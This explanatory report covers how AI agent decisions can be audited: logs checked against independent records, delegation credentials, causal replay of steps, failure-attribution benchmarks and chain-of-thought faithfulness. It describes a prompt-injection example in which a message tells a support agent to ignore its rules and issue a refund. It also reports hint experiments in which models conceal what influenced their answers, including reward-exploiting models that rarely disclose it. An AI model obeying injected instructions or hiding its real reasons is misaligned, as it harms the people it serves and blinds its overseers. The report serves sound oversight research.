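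Comparing the log with a record from another source worked much better. Dai and colleagues had a separate program record everything the harness and the model exchanged, each process the harness started and each file it changed. Anything in this second record but missing from the log was an omission, and anything only in the log was a fabrication or an alteration. With the comparison rules fixed in advance, the method found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records. The rules took some work to get right. On an earlier set of records, the method wrongly flagged 37 of 115 originals, even after allowing for the exceptions Dai and colleagues had named beforehand.

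The tests covered five harnesses and fourteen short programming tasks, so the detection rates may not carry over to lending. The need for a second source doesn't depend on those rates. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an operator can leave out an action without changing anyone else's records, signatures and hashes on the operator's own entries cannot establish that every action complied. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) acknowledges this limit by listing completeness as a non-goal. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes numbering the messages on each channel separately so that a missing one leaves a visible gap, but this works only on channels that somebody is watching.

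The lender may already have second sources. If another firm supplies the scoring tool, that firm can log each request and the score it returned. The lender's mail system can log the refusal letters. Neither log would have exposed the mistake about the woman's debt, because the file listed the debt and every accurate record of the process would show that.

### Recording who acted for whom

The chain of responsibility is hardest to record when several firms are involved. Suppose a loan officer starts the lender's agent, which asks a credit bureau's agent for a report, and the bureau's agent passes part of the job to an identity-checking service at a third firm. The service's log might show only that the bureau sent a request.

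*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out what people who oversee agents would need to see. *Provable Authority* (2026) summarises a related proposal to give each running instance of an AI system an identifier that links it to an accountable party. The bureau could then tell the lender's loan agent from its marketing agent, and one run of the loan agent from another.

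An identifier doesn't show that the agent had permission to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a digital credential that lets outsiders verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that the person permitted the action. Cryptography links the credential to that person's digital identity.

Agents often use a person's account. If the loan agent logs in to the bureau's website as the officer, the bureau's records will show that the officer requested the report. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation. It recommends that access tokens, the small pieces of data a program presents to show what it may do, name both the user who delegated the task and the agent that carried it out.

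In a longer chain, each link has to add its own evidence. The officer's token might allow the loan agent to "read the credit report for application 4471, today only". The loan agent would pass on a token with the same permission or a narrower one, and each later agent would do the same. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, would require systems to validate the whole chain and ensure that permissions never widen along it. The identity-checking service could then trace the request back to the officer.

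Most systems do not yet do this. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of agents trace a request back to the person who authorized it. *AIP* (2026) reports a similar gap in the two dominant protocols, MCP, through which agents call tools, and A2A, through which they work with one another. When one agent delegates a task to another, neither protocol verifies the first agent's authority or records the delegation. *AIP* also cites a 2025 scan by Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which had authentication. *AIP* proposes a replacement, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but a survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), also finds that these protocols standardize only broad permissions.

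Payments are further along. As *Provable Authority* describes it, Google's Agent Payments Protocol has users sign a mandate, and a hash ties that mandate to the contents of a particular transaction. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues note that a draft internet standard for agent identity lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, including the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that an agent had permission to send a credit report, but not where it sent the report.

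### How far current systems fall short

Nian and colleagues support their claim of a widespread gap with an automated security scan of six prominent open-source agent projects. The scan searched the projects' code for known weaknesses and reported 617 findings, classing 269 as critical. Of all the findings, 64 per cent concerned tools that accept input from a language model without checking it.

The scan is weak evidence about auditability because it did not examine any records. Nian and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a system with unchecked inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The scan's count may also be too high. When they ran a later version of the same program on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings and classified 615 of them as probable false positives. In the scan of six projects, only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier.

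Dai and colleagues, who work independently of that group, examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept a log that only accepts additions but that the framework itself writes. The study used language models to examine the frameworks. A second model agreed with the first on fifteen of the sixteen, but people did not check this particular result.

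Ordinary logs also have gaps that nobody intended. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing in this way from 19 of 28 runs. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent.

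### What better records cost

Computing time is a small part of the burden of keeping records. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, scans it for signs of an attack, checks it against the operator's policies and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local deployment, the program added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and it delayed 1 per cent of calls by more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

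If the loan agent makes three tool calls for each of 100,000 applications, the checks would add roughly 40 minutes of waiting a year in total across all applicants. The figure comes from the program's developers, two of whom also wrote *Auditable Agents*, and it does not cover a busy system spread across several firms. The program also misses any call that doesn't go through its software library, so a short delay per call is not evidence that it checks every call.

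Developers of other systems report even lower overhead for narrower tasks. On one laptop, the checks in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* took about 174 microseconds for a request with one tool call. *Governed MCP* (2026) gives 0.73 microseconds for writing a hash-chained entry. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding items to a plain list, but still handled about 44,600 events a second on a single processor core. These figures come from different measurements on different machines, but they all indicate that hashing and signing will rarely slow an agent noticeably.

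Storage costs more, particularly if the lender keeps a second record to check its logs against. Dai and colleagues calculate that their second record must be at least 1.08 times the size of the logs, and in the form they kept it, it was 2.78 times the size. The longer the lender keeps such records, the more personal data it has to protect. Nian and colleagues acknowledge they have not worked out how to reconcile detailed records with laws that limit how much personal data a firm may hold.

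The greatest demand may be on people's time. The 8.3 milliseconds excludes any wait for a human reviewer, during which the agent stops completely. If the lender wants a person to spend two minutes on each of 20,000 refusals, the reviews will take about 670 hours a year. Recording the approvals would add almost no time to that.

### Recovering information when the log is missing

When there is no log, some information may survive in the text the agents produced. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark for groups of agents that write a text together. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes how likely it is to choose certain words. An auditor who holds all the keys can score each stretch of the finished text against each key and estimate which agent wrote it.

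In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. Language models guessing from the text alone got less than a third right. The method works only if every agent adds its signal as it writes. Heavy rewriting gradually removes the signal, and the tests did not cover attempts to forge or erase it.

Finding the agent responsible for a mistake was much harder. Nian, Cao and colleagues took transcripts of agents failing at tasks, removed the agents' names and used the watermark to restore them. Existing fault-finding methods then identified the right agent in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of cases, compared with at most 4.2 per cent without the watermark. When the names were left in, they succeeded in only 33 to 54 per cent. Much of the difficulty therefore has causes other than missing logs.

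*Auditable Agents* (Nian and colleagues) acknowledges that no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace. If the lender lost its log but still had the woman's refusal letter, a watermark might identify which agent wrote "too much existing debt", but it would not recover the file or the score, or show whether anyone had approved the refusal.

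## Finding which step caused a decision

Even if the lender had kept the old file, its log would only have shown the order of the agent's steps: retrieval, model call, score, refusal. Order rules out some causes, because nothing can cause an earlier event. But the other three steps all came before the refusal, so the engineers couldn't tell from the order alone which one caused it.

Blaming the step that did the harm can miss the earlier step where the agent decided to do it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moved the money, but the agent had made the decision one step earlier, so a developer who changed the refund tool would be working on the wrong part.

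Blaming the earliest mistake doesn't work either, because agents sometimes recover from mistakes. If the loan agent had misspelled the woman's name in one search and found her with the next, the misspelling would be the first error in the log but wouldn't have caused the refusal. If the agent also wrote out its reasoning, that text may not match what produced the decision.

### An effect as a difference between outcomes

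To test whether a step mattered, engineers can change it, run the agent on from there and see whether the outcome changes. The step's effect is the average outcome after the change minus the outcome that really occurred:

effect of step k = E[Y | step k changed] − y

Here y is the original run's outcome, written as a number, and E[Y | step k changed] is the average outcome over many reruns with step k changed. Engineers need an average because the model's randomness can make two reruns end differently.

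The formula leaves open what the steps after k should do during a rerun. Mahale distinguishes three possibilities:

- Later steps decide again with new random numbers. Mahale calls the result the marginal total effect, and "new-randomness effect" is a plainer name for it.
- Later steps decide again with the random numbers from the original run. They can respond to the change, but they have the same luck as before. This gives the same-randomness effect (in Mahale's terms, the common-random-numbers total effect).
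- Later steps repeat exactly what they did in the original run, whatever the change. This gives the direct effect, a measure that statisticians have used since the 1990s.

### A four-step example

Mahale compares these measures on an artificial chain of four steps, each of which comes out as 0 or 1. The original is purely symbolic, but a simplified loan agent could work the same way:

1. The agent picks one of two greetings for its letter at random.
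2. It retrieves the woman's file. The database holds two copies, and the agent is equally likely to get the old copy, which lists the debt (1), or the current one, which doesn't (0).
3. It picks one of two headings for its notes at random.
4. It calls the scoring tool and gets back a poor score (1) or a good one (0). The score matches the file with probability q = 0.9. Otherwise it comes out the wrong way round.

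The outcome depends on the file and the score, with weight w = 0.5 on the file:

y = w × file + (1 − w) × score

The agent declines the loan if y is 1, passes the application to a person if y is 0.5, and approves the loan if y is 0. The greeting and the heading do not appear in the formula, so they cannot affect the outcome.

In the original run, the four steps had the values 0, 1, 1, 1. The agent got the old copy and a poor score, so y was 1 and the agent declined the loan. The software had drawn the random number 0.770 for the scoring step, and any number below 0.9 makes the score match the file.

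Suppose the engineers measure the new-randomness effect of the greeting. They pick the greeting again and rerun everything after it, including the retrieval. Half the time the agent gets the current copy, so the average outcome falls to 0.5 and the greeting's effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. If they start from the retrieval instead, the average and the effect are the same. The greeting appears to matter as much as the file only because rerunning from the greeting also repeats the retrieval.

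The heading and the scoring step get equal effects for the same reason. Both come after the retrieval, so the agent keeps the old copy. The score comes out poor nine times in ten, so the average outcome is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 and both effects are −0.05. Mahale proves that the two effects in each pair are equal on every run of the chain, so more reruns would never distinguish the greeting's effect from the retrieval's.

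If the engineers change the greeting but keep the original random numbers, the agent gets the same old copy and the same poor score, so the greeting's effect is exactly zero. If they redraw the retrieval instead, the agent gets the current copy half the time. The random number for scoring is still 0.770, so the score follows the file, and the agent approves the loan when it gets the current copy. The average outcome is 0.5, and the retrieval's effect is −0.50.

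To measure the retrieval's direct effect, they hold the score at poor regardless of which file is retrieved. The current copy then lowers y only to 0.5, so the average is 0.75 and the direct effect is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 of the retrieval's effect passed through the score.

| Step | New-randomness effect | Same-randomness effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
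| File retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Heading | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Scoring | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The direct effect also has a weakness, because it pairs the current file with a poor score, a combination the scoring step would produce only one time in ten. Mahale therefore recommends reporting, along with any direct effect, how plausible the fixed steps are.

### When the decisive step shows no effect

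The same-randomness effect seems to be the best of the three measures because it is zero for the greeting and the heading but usually not for the retrieval. On about one run in ten, it is exactly zero for the retrieval too.

If the random number for the scoring step had been 0.95, the score would have been reversed. The old copy would then produce a good score, and y would be 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. The current copy would produce a poor score, and y would be 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The agent would pass the application to a person in either case. The file and the score change the outcome by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the retrieval has no total effect, although its direct effect is still 0.25 in size. The new-randomness effect is also zero on these runs. The scoring number fell in the range that reverses the score in 9.74 per cent of 20,000 simulated runs.

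An exact zero requires the file and the score to have equal weight, and Mahale found no exact zeros at five other values of w. At other weights, the effect can still be close to zero. With w = 0.6, the retrieval's effect on an unlucky run like this one would be −0.10 instead of −0.50, and an engineer might dismiss it as noise.

The zero is correct in one sense, because with that unlucky number a current file would not have changed the outcome. An applicant who asked whether it would have got her the loan should be told no. But engineers who wrongly concluded that the retrieval did nothing would leave the fault in place for the other nine runs in ten. If the log includes the number 0.95, they can see that a reversed score produced the zero. This is one of Mahale's reasons for wanting random numbers in the record.

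Opposing influences also make it hard to say what share of a step's effect passed through later steps. A retrieval might directly support approval but cause a later check to raise a flag. In one of Mahale's examples, the total effect is +0.30 and the direct effect is −0.10, so +0.40, or 133 per cent of the total, must have passed through later steps. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this share before discovering that statisticians had described the problem in the 1990s.

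### Where the outcome was settled

Shah noticed earlier that rerunning an agent from a harmless step can make that step look important, and proposed a different remedy. Shah's software looks for the "point of commitment", the latest step where rerunning with new randomness has an effect clearly different from zero. Deciding again could still have rescued the run up to that step, but the outcome was settled afterward.

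When Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of the four-step chain, it picked the scoring step every time. In 52 of those runs, however, the retrieval step had the largest same-randomness effect. The two methods disagree because retrieving the old file did not settle the outcome, since the score still had a one-in-ten chance of coming out good, but the file affected the outcome more than the luck of the scoring step did.

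The scoring step is the last point at which a check could have prevented the refusal, but the retrieval step is the one the lender needs to repair. An engineer who reports "the cause" without saying which of these she means could send a colleague to the wrong component.

The disagreement arises only if the scoring step is partly random. If the file always determined the score, rerunning the scoring step would never change the outcome, and Shah's rule would also pick the retrieval. The refund tool in Shah's example works this way, because the call only carries out a decision the agent has already made. Shah also tested the rule on an artificial three-step chain with a decisive middle step, and it correctly picked that step.

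### Steps that never vary and steps that fail together

So far the engineers have changed each step by letting the agent take it again, which researchers call resampling. Resampling can't detect a step's effect if the step always gives the same result. In the original loan case, the database held only one version of the woman's file, so retrieving it again would return the same old debt, and all three measures would be zero. Mahale describes a zero like this as the absence of a measurement, and recommends checking how often resampling changed the step.

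The engineers would have to put in a corrected file themselves. Shah's software allows this and can also force a different action, edit the agent's history or switch to another model. However, the result depends on which replacement someone chooses. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several small corrections to a step, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if any of the corrections turns failure into success. With enough attempts, a rerun could succeed by chance and make a harmless step look responsible.

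Some methods instead delete or neutralize a step, according to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026). Mahale rejects deletion because it puts the system in a situation it would not normally meet. If the loan agent had no file, it would probably refuse every applicant, so the engineers would learn nothing about the debt.

The fault may also lie outside the agent's steps. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which studies losses by financial agents, notes that three earlier methods, including *CausalFlow*, change only what the agent does and cannot identify a fault in the infrastructure as the cause. Replacing the woman's file would show that the retrieved data mattered, but the engineers would still have to find out why nobody had removed the debt from the database.

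A failure is also hard to trace when it depends on two mistakes. Suppose the lender adds a step that checks the file's age, and the agent refuses the woman only because it retrieved an old file and the check missed it. Correcting either mistake would have got her the loan. Each step therefore appears fully responsible, and counting both gives two refusals when there was only one.

Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each step's share is the change that occurs when it goes wrong, averaged over every order in which the steps could go wrong. Here, nothing changes until both the retrieval and the check have failed, so whichever fails second gets all the responsibility. Each comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets half.

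In a test with a known answer, Shah's software assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and almost nothing to a third. The correct total was 0.91. Ten steps can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the software tries only a sample of the possible orders. Mahale's measures assess each step separately and do not cover failures caused by several steps together.

### What replay requires

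All of these methods depend on replay, or rerunning a recorded trajectory with one step changed. Engineers need the stored inputs, tool results, component versions and random numbers. They also need a language model that always produces the same output for the same input, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

Most language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so repeated runs should be identical. Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero to write about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave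 his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The output for the woman's application could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server. When two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and every later word may then change.

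Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. The change made the software slower: in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62 per cent longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent after developers added the same calculations to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, so they can repeat an output at temperatures above zero.

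A lender that runs its own model could use these tools, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on the supplier to use them, and the supplier may change its hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors can also significantly change a model's responses. Mahale concludes that a replay is valid only on the same hardware and software as the original run.

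When exact replay is impossible, engineers can still measure the error. Shah's software calculates how often an unchanged replay takes the same actions as the original. Mahale adds that nobody should report an effect smaller than the variation between unchanged replays. If 4 per cent of unchanged replays turn the refusal into an approval, a 3-point effect is too small to report.

Keeping the random numbers the same after a change is even harder. If the software takes them from one continuous sequence, a single extra word early in the rerun shifts every number after it. Mahale would instead calculate each number from the identity of the run, the step and the repetition, so that an extra word in one step cannot affect the numbers in the next. But a corrected file changes the probability of each word, so the same random number may select a different word.

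A method called maximal coupling keeps the choices as similar as possible if the software has both sets of probabilities. When the two sets differ by 18 per cent, it selects the same word in 82 per cent of cases. In Mahale's tests, reusing the random number selected the same word in 41 per cent of cases with a vocabulary of 32 words, and in as few as 0.4 per cent with a vocabulary of 100,000. Mahale made up the probabilities for these tests, so only the 82 per cent figure, which follows from the mathematics, would apply to a real model.

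Replay is also harder when the agent's tools act on the world. A replay should not send the woman a second refusal letter or make another credit enquiry in her name. Shah avoids this by using stand-in tools that return prepared answers, and leaves real tools with side effects for later work. The lender could reuse the credit bureau's original reply in the same way. But if the corrected file led the agent to send the bureau a new query, there would be no stored reply to use.

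### Four levels of record

Mahale turns these needs into a specification with twelve requirements, grouped into levels. The first level, L0, is roughly what EU law will require, and each later level includes the ones before it.

| Level | What the record makes possible | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitoring the system as a whole | Technical documentation, and logs as detailed as the provider chooses |
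| L1 | Reconstructing the steps behind one decision | The order and type of each step, its input and output, and the rule that produced the decision |
| L2 | Rerunning a changed step with the original randomness | Random numbers, word probabilities, hardware and software versions, the outside data each tool read, and whether each tool is safe to run again |
| L3 | Defending the result against a challenge | Logs kept as long as the documentation, a list of who holds which part, and a count of cases in which a measure was undefined |

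Mahale says most observability tools already reach L1. That may be optimistic, since Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from SWE-agent's logs. The larger gap is between L1 and L2. Recording random numbers adds almost no overhead if designers plan for it, but nobody can add them afterwards. Word probabilities add the most overhead, but a lender that left them out would get less precise estimates.

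One L1 requirement is that the rule producing the final decision must not involve a language model, because the model's own variation would blur every measured effect. The lender's agent would meet this requirement, since it compares a score with a cut-off. An agent that used a language model to make the final decision would not, however good its logs were.

L2 is also more than some investigations need. The engineers could run the agent 100 times with the old file and 100 times with the current one, using new random numbers each time. In the four-step chain, the average outcome would be about 0.95 with the old file and 0.05 with the current one, while comparing the two greetings in the same way would show no difference. This method avoids the false alarm about the greeting because neither group depends on the random numbers used in the original run.

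This comparison would be enough to justify a repair, because it shows how the agent generally treats the two files. It doesn't show what would have happened on the woman's own run, where the score might have gone the opposite way. Answering her question requires the random numbers from her original run, unless reruns with the same file nearly always end the same way.

No provider has tried to meet the specification, and Mahale's cost estimates come from reasoning rather than measurement.

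### How well software finds the responsible step

Since few records allow an exact replay, many researchers have tried a less demanding method, using software to read the record of a failed run and identify the step responsible. They usually report two scores. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the software identifies the right step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agent accuracy is the coarser of the two. An agent may act many times in one run, so software can pick the wrong step and still identify the right agent.

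*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first dataset for this task. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels.

In the main tests, GPT-4o's best agent accuracy was 53.5 per cent, when it read the whole log at once, and its best step accuracy was 14.2 per cent, when it judged one step at a time. Random guessing would have scored about 21 per cent for agents and 12 per cent for steps, averaged over the same test settings. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

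The software was more useful for finding patterns. In the one hand-designed system, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures. A lender could use that to decide which component to work on first, but it would do little to help an applicant who asks why she was refused.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that Who&When is unrealistically hard because its logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. Their dataset, TraceElephant, contains complete records of 220 failures. A software agent that could search a complete record found the step that caused the failure in 30.3 per cent of runs. Its accuracy dropped to about 17 per cent when the inputs and the description of the system were removed. Having this information helped much more than letting the agent replay the steps it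 already suspected, which raised its accuracy from 30.3 to only 33.3 per cent.

The decisive step is harder to find in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures in which the decisive error typically came 48 steps before the end of the run. The best existing method found the right step in 13.2 per cent of them, and the paper's own method, RCTA, found it in 24.1 per cent.

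*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score of 2026, using a much simpler program trained to compare the words and letter sequences in each step with those in the run's other steps. On Who&When Pro, a dataset of 6,257 failures that researchers caused by planting errors, the program found the right step in 90.9 per cent of runs, or 88.5 per cent if each type of agent software counts equally.

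| Dataset | Failures | Best method | Step accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (2025) | 184 natural | GPT-4o, one step at a time | 14.2% | 12% for random guessing |
| TraceElephant | 220 natural | Software agent with replay | 33.3% | 30.3% without replay |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | RCTA | 24.1% | 13.2% for the best earlier method |
| CatchBench | 126 natural | RecordRoute | 37.5% | 34.9% for ASCon, another trained method |
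| Who&When Pro | 6,257 planted | RecordRoute | 88.5% | 77.1% for ASCon |

RecordRoute's accuracy on planted errors is a poor guide to its accuracy on real failures. It scored 27.1 per cent on 218 natural failures from TraceElephant. Its accuracy on planted errors was still 86.8 per cent after Duan and colleagues hid the task and the content words, which suggests that planted errors have a recognisable form whatever their subject. On agent software it had not seen in training, RecordRoute found the right step in 49.0 per cent of runs, slightly below the 49.4 per cent that always choosing the last step would have scored.

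RecordRoute may still help narrow a search. The runs in CatchBench average about nine steps, and the right step was among RecordRoute's first three choices 77.8 per cent of the time.

Low scores on natural failures may partly reflect disagreement about the right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labelled 289 runs disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, for example, while another thinks it could reasonably start by writing code. The paper also reports that language models that answer several times produce a range of attributions matching the experts' different views. It concludes that earlier benchmarks made the models look worse than they are. That is probably true to some extent, but a model that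 gives several answers also has more chances to match one of several accepted labels.

The datasets define the responsible step differently. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success, while Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If the loan agent had a step for checking the age of files and that check missed the old debt, the responsible step would be the retrieval under the first definition and the check under the second.

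Experts assigned the labels by reading logs and judging what a correction would have done, rather than by replay. Even perfect accuracy on natural failures would therefore show only that a method agrees with the experts, who could be wrong about the cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends keeping people involved in attributing failures.

### The experiment that nobody has run

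If ordinary logs already showed which steps caused a decision, it would matter less that few systems reach L2. Mahale designed an experiment to test whether logs do this. It would rank the steps in each decision by three signals that observability tools already display: how long a step took, how much text it produced, and whether it was the final action. It would then compare these rankings with a ranking by same-randomness effect, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

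Mahale predicts a correlation below 0.5. The main prediction is that the log-based rankings will favour recent and wordy steps, even after allowing for how much each step mattered. Mahale also expects that in some decisions the most important step will look negligible in the log.

Mahale published this plan in September 2026 without running the experiment, because it requires a live system in a regulated field and none was available. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its measures have been tested only on artificial chains with a few coin-toss decisions. It proves that the measures can disagree, but does not show how often they would in a real lending agent.

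*Bridge Evidence* (2026) offers a little evidence from a related task. It removes one document at a time from the ten results of an agent's search and replays the run from that point. It reports that how useful a document is judged to be outside the run does not predict how much it affects the agent's search. This fits Mahale's prediction, but the experiment removes documents rather than steps and does not test the signals that observability tools display.

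If ordinary logs track causes well, the lender could find most faults with an L1 record and save the cost of storing word probabilities. Mahale has not yet decided how many decisions the experiment needs, because that depends on how much the results vary between unchanged replays of a live system.

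## Whether a model's stated reasoning or internal workings show why it decided

Replay can show that a model call was decisive without showing why the model answered as it did. If the lender's engineers trace the refusal to the step where the language model picked out the figures, they still won't know why it picked the old debt. They could look for the reason in the model's chain of thought (the text it writes before its answer) or in the numbers it computes internally.

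### Faithfulness and monitorability

For the woman's file, the chain of thought might read, "She owes $9,000 on an older loan, which is high for her income. The scoring tool needs this figure." This text gives the model's actual reason only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer. If her postcode alone determined which figures the model chose, the text is unfaithful even if it sounds sensible.

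Monitorability, a less demanding property, is the degree to which someone who reads the text can predict or detect what the model does. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measure two parts of it, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. They found that several leading models of the time scored highly on both.

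A text can score well on coverage and still be unfaithful, because it can give a complete argument for an answer that the model reached another way. An unfaithful text can also be useful. If the model wrote "older loan" whenever a file was out of date, the lender could find outdated files by searching for those words, even if they had no effect on the figures the model chose.

### The hint experiments

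It is hard to check whether a chain of thought is faithful because nobody has an independent list of the model's real reasons to compare it with. Researchers get around this by planting a reason themselves. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the answers to the sample questions in a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the planted suggestion, but their explanations didn't mention it.

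Those models predate the current reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on two reasoning models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it on twelve models whose weights are public. It works like this:

1. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in this subject believes the answer is C."
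3. If the answer changes to C, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced the model. All other cases drop out.
4. A second language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of cases in which the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint, out of those where the hint influenced its answer. Young reports that the Anthropic study found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. When a model had learned in training to exploit hints for reward, its stated reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

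Young's rates were higher, averaging 69.7 per cent over 10,276 influenced cases and ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The rates also depended heavily on the kind of hint. The texts acknowledged a leaked answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases and the professor in 53.9 per cent, but a claim that the model itself had given the same answer before in only 35.5 per cent. That last result should worry a lender, because a note in the woman's file that the lender had already refused her once would be a similar kind of influence.

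These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the Anthropic figure, and suggests that the difference could come from more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader test of what counts as acknowledgment. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports average rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent from three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases. Young also asked each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance. The method would wrongly count those cases as unfaithful because the model didn't acknowledge an influence that wasn't there.

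So the lender can't look up a faithfulness rate for its model and apply it to loans. It could run its own test by adding a line such as "a senior underwriter considers this applicant a poor risk" to some test files, then counting how often the line changes the figures and how often that influence is acknowledged in the model's text. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a related test that needs no planted hint. A model plays a loan officer for 2,500 synthetic applications, and software looks for features of the applications that affect the model's decisions but don't appear in its chain of thought.

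Researchers can also edit a model's chain of thought to test whether its answer depends on it. Lanham and colleagues cut chains short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied widely from task to task, so a model may rely on its chain of thought for arithmetic but hardly use it when reading a loan file.

### The text that readers actually see

Most people who deal with the lender would see only the model's final answer, which leaves out much of its chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched both the chain of thought and the final answer for words connected with that hint.

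| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

With one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93 per cent of the chains of thought contained such a word, but none of the 819 final answers did. A word search is a crude measure because it misses paraphrases and counts chains of thought that mention the professor only to dismiss him. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a refusal letter based on the final answer could easily omit something the model had written in its chain of thought.

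The lender may not be able to get the fuller text. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its reasoning models' chains of thought, whereas Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text. The reason for a decision can also be lost in a summary, which may omit the sentence that stated it.

### Detecting a fault without a full explanation

Von Arx and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that chains of thought can be informative even when they are unfaithful. Young's results support this, since the chains of thought contained hint-related words far more often than the answers did.

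Their argument is strongest when a fault recurs. Suppose old debts lead to ten wrongful refusals a year, and the debt's influence shows in the chain of thought in only a quarter of such cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that it shows in at least one of the ten texts is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. Someone would still have to read that text and realise that the debt was out of date. One such text could give the engineers the clue they need, but three in four applicants would not find the real reason for their own refusal in the text.

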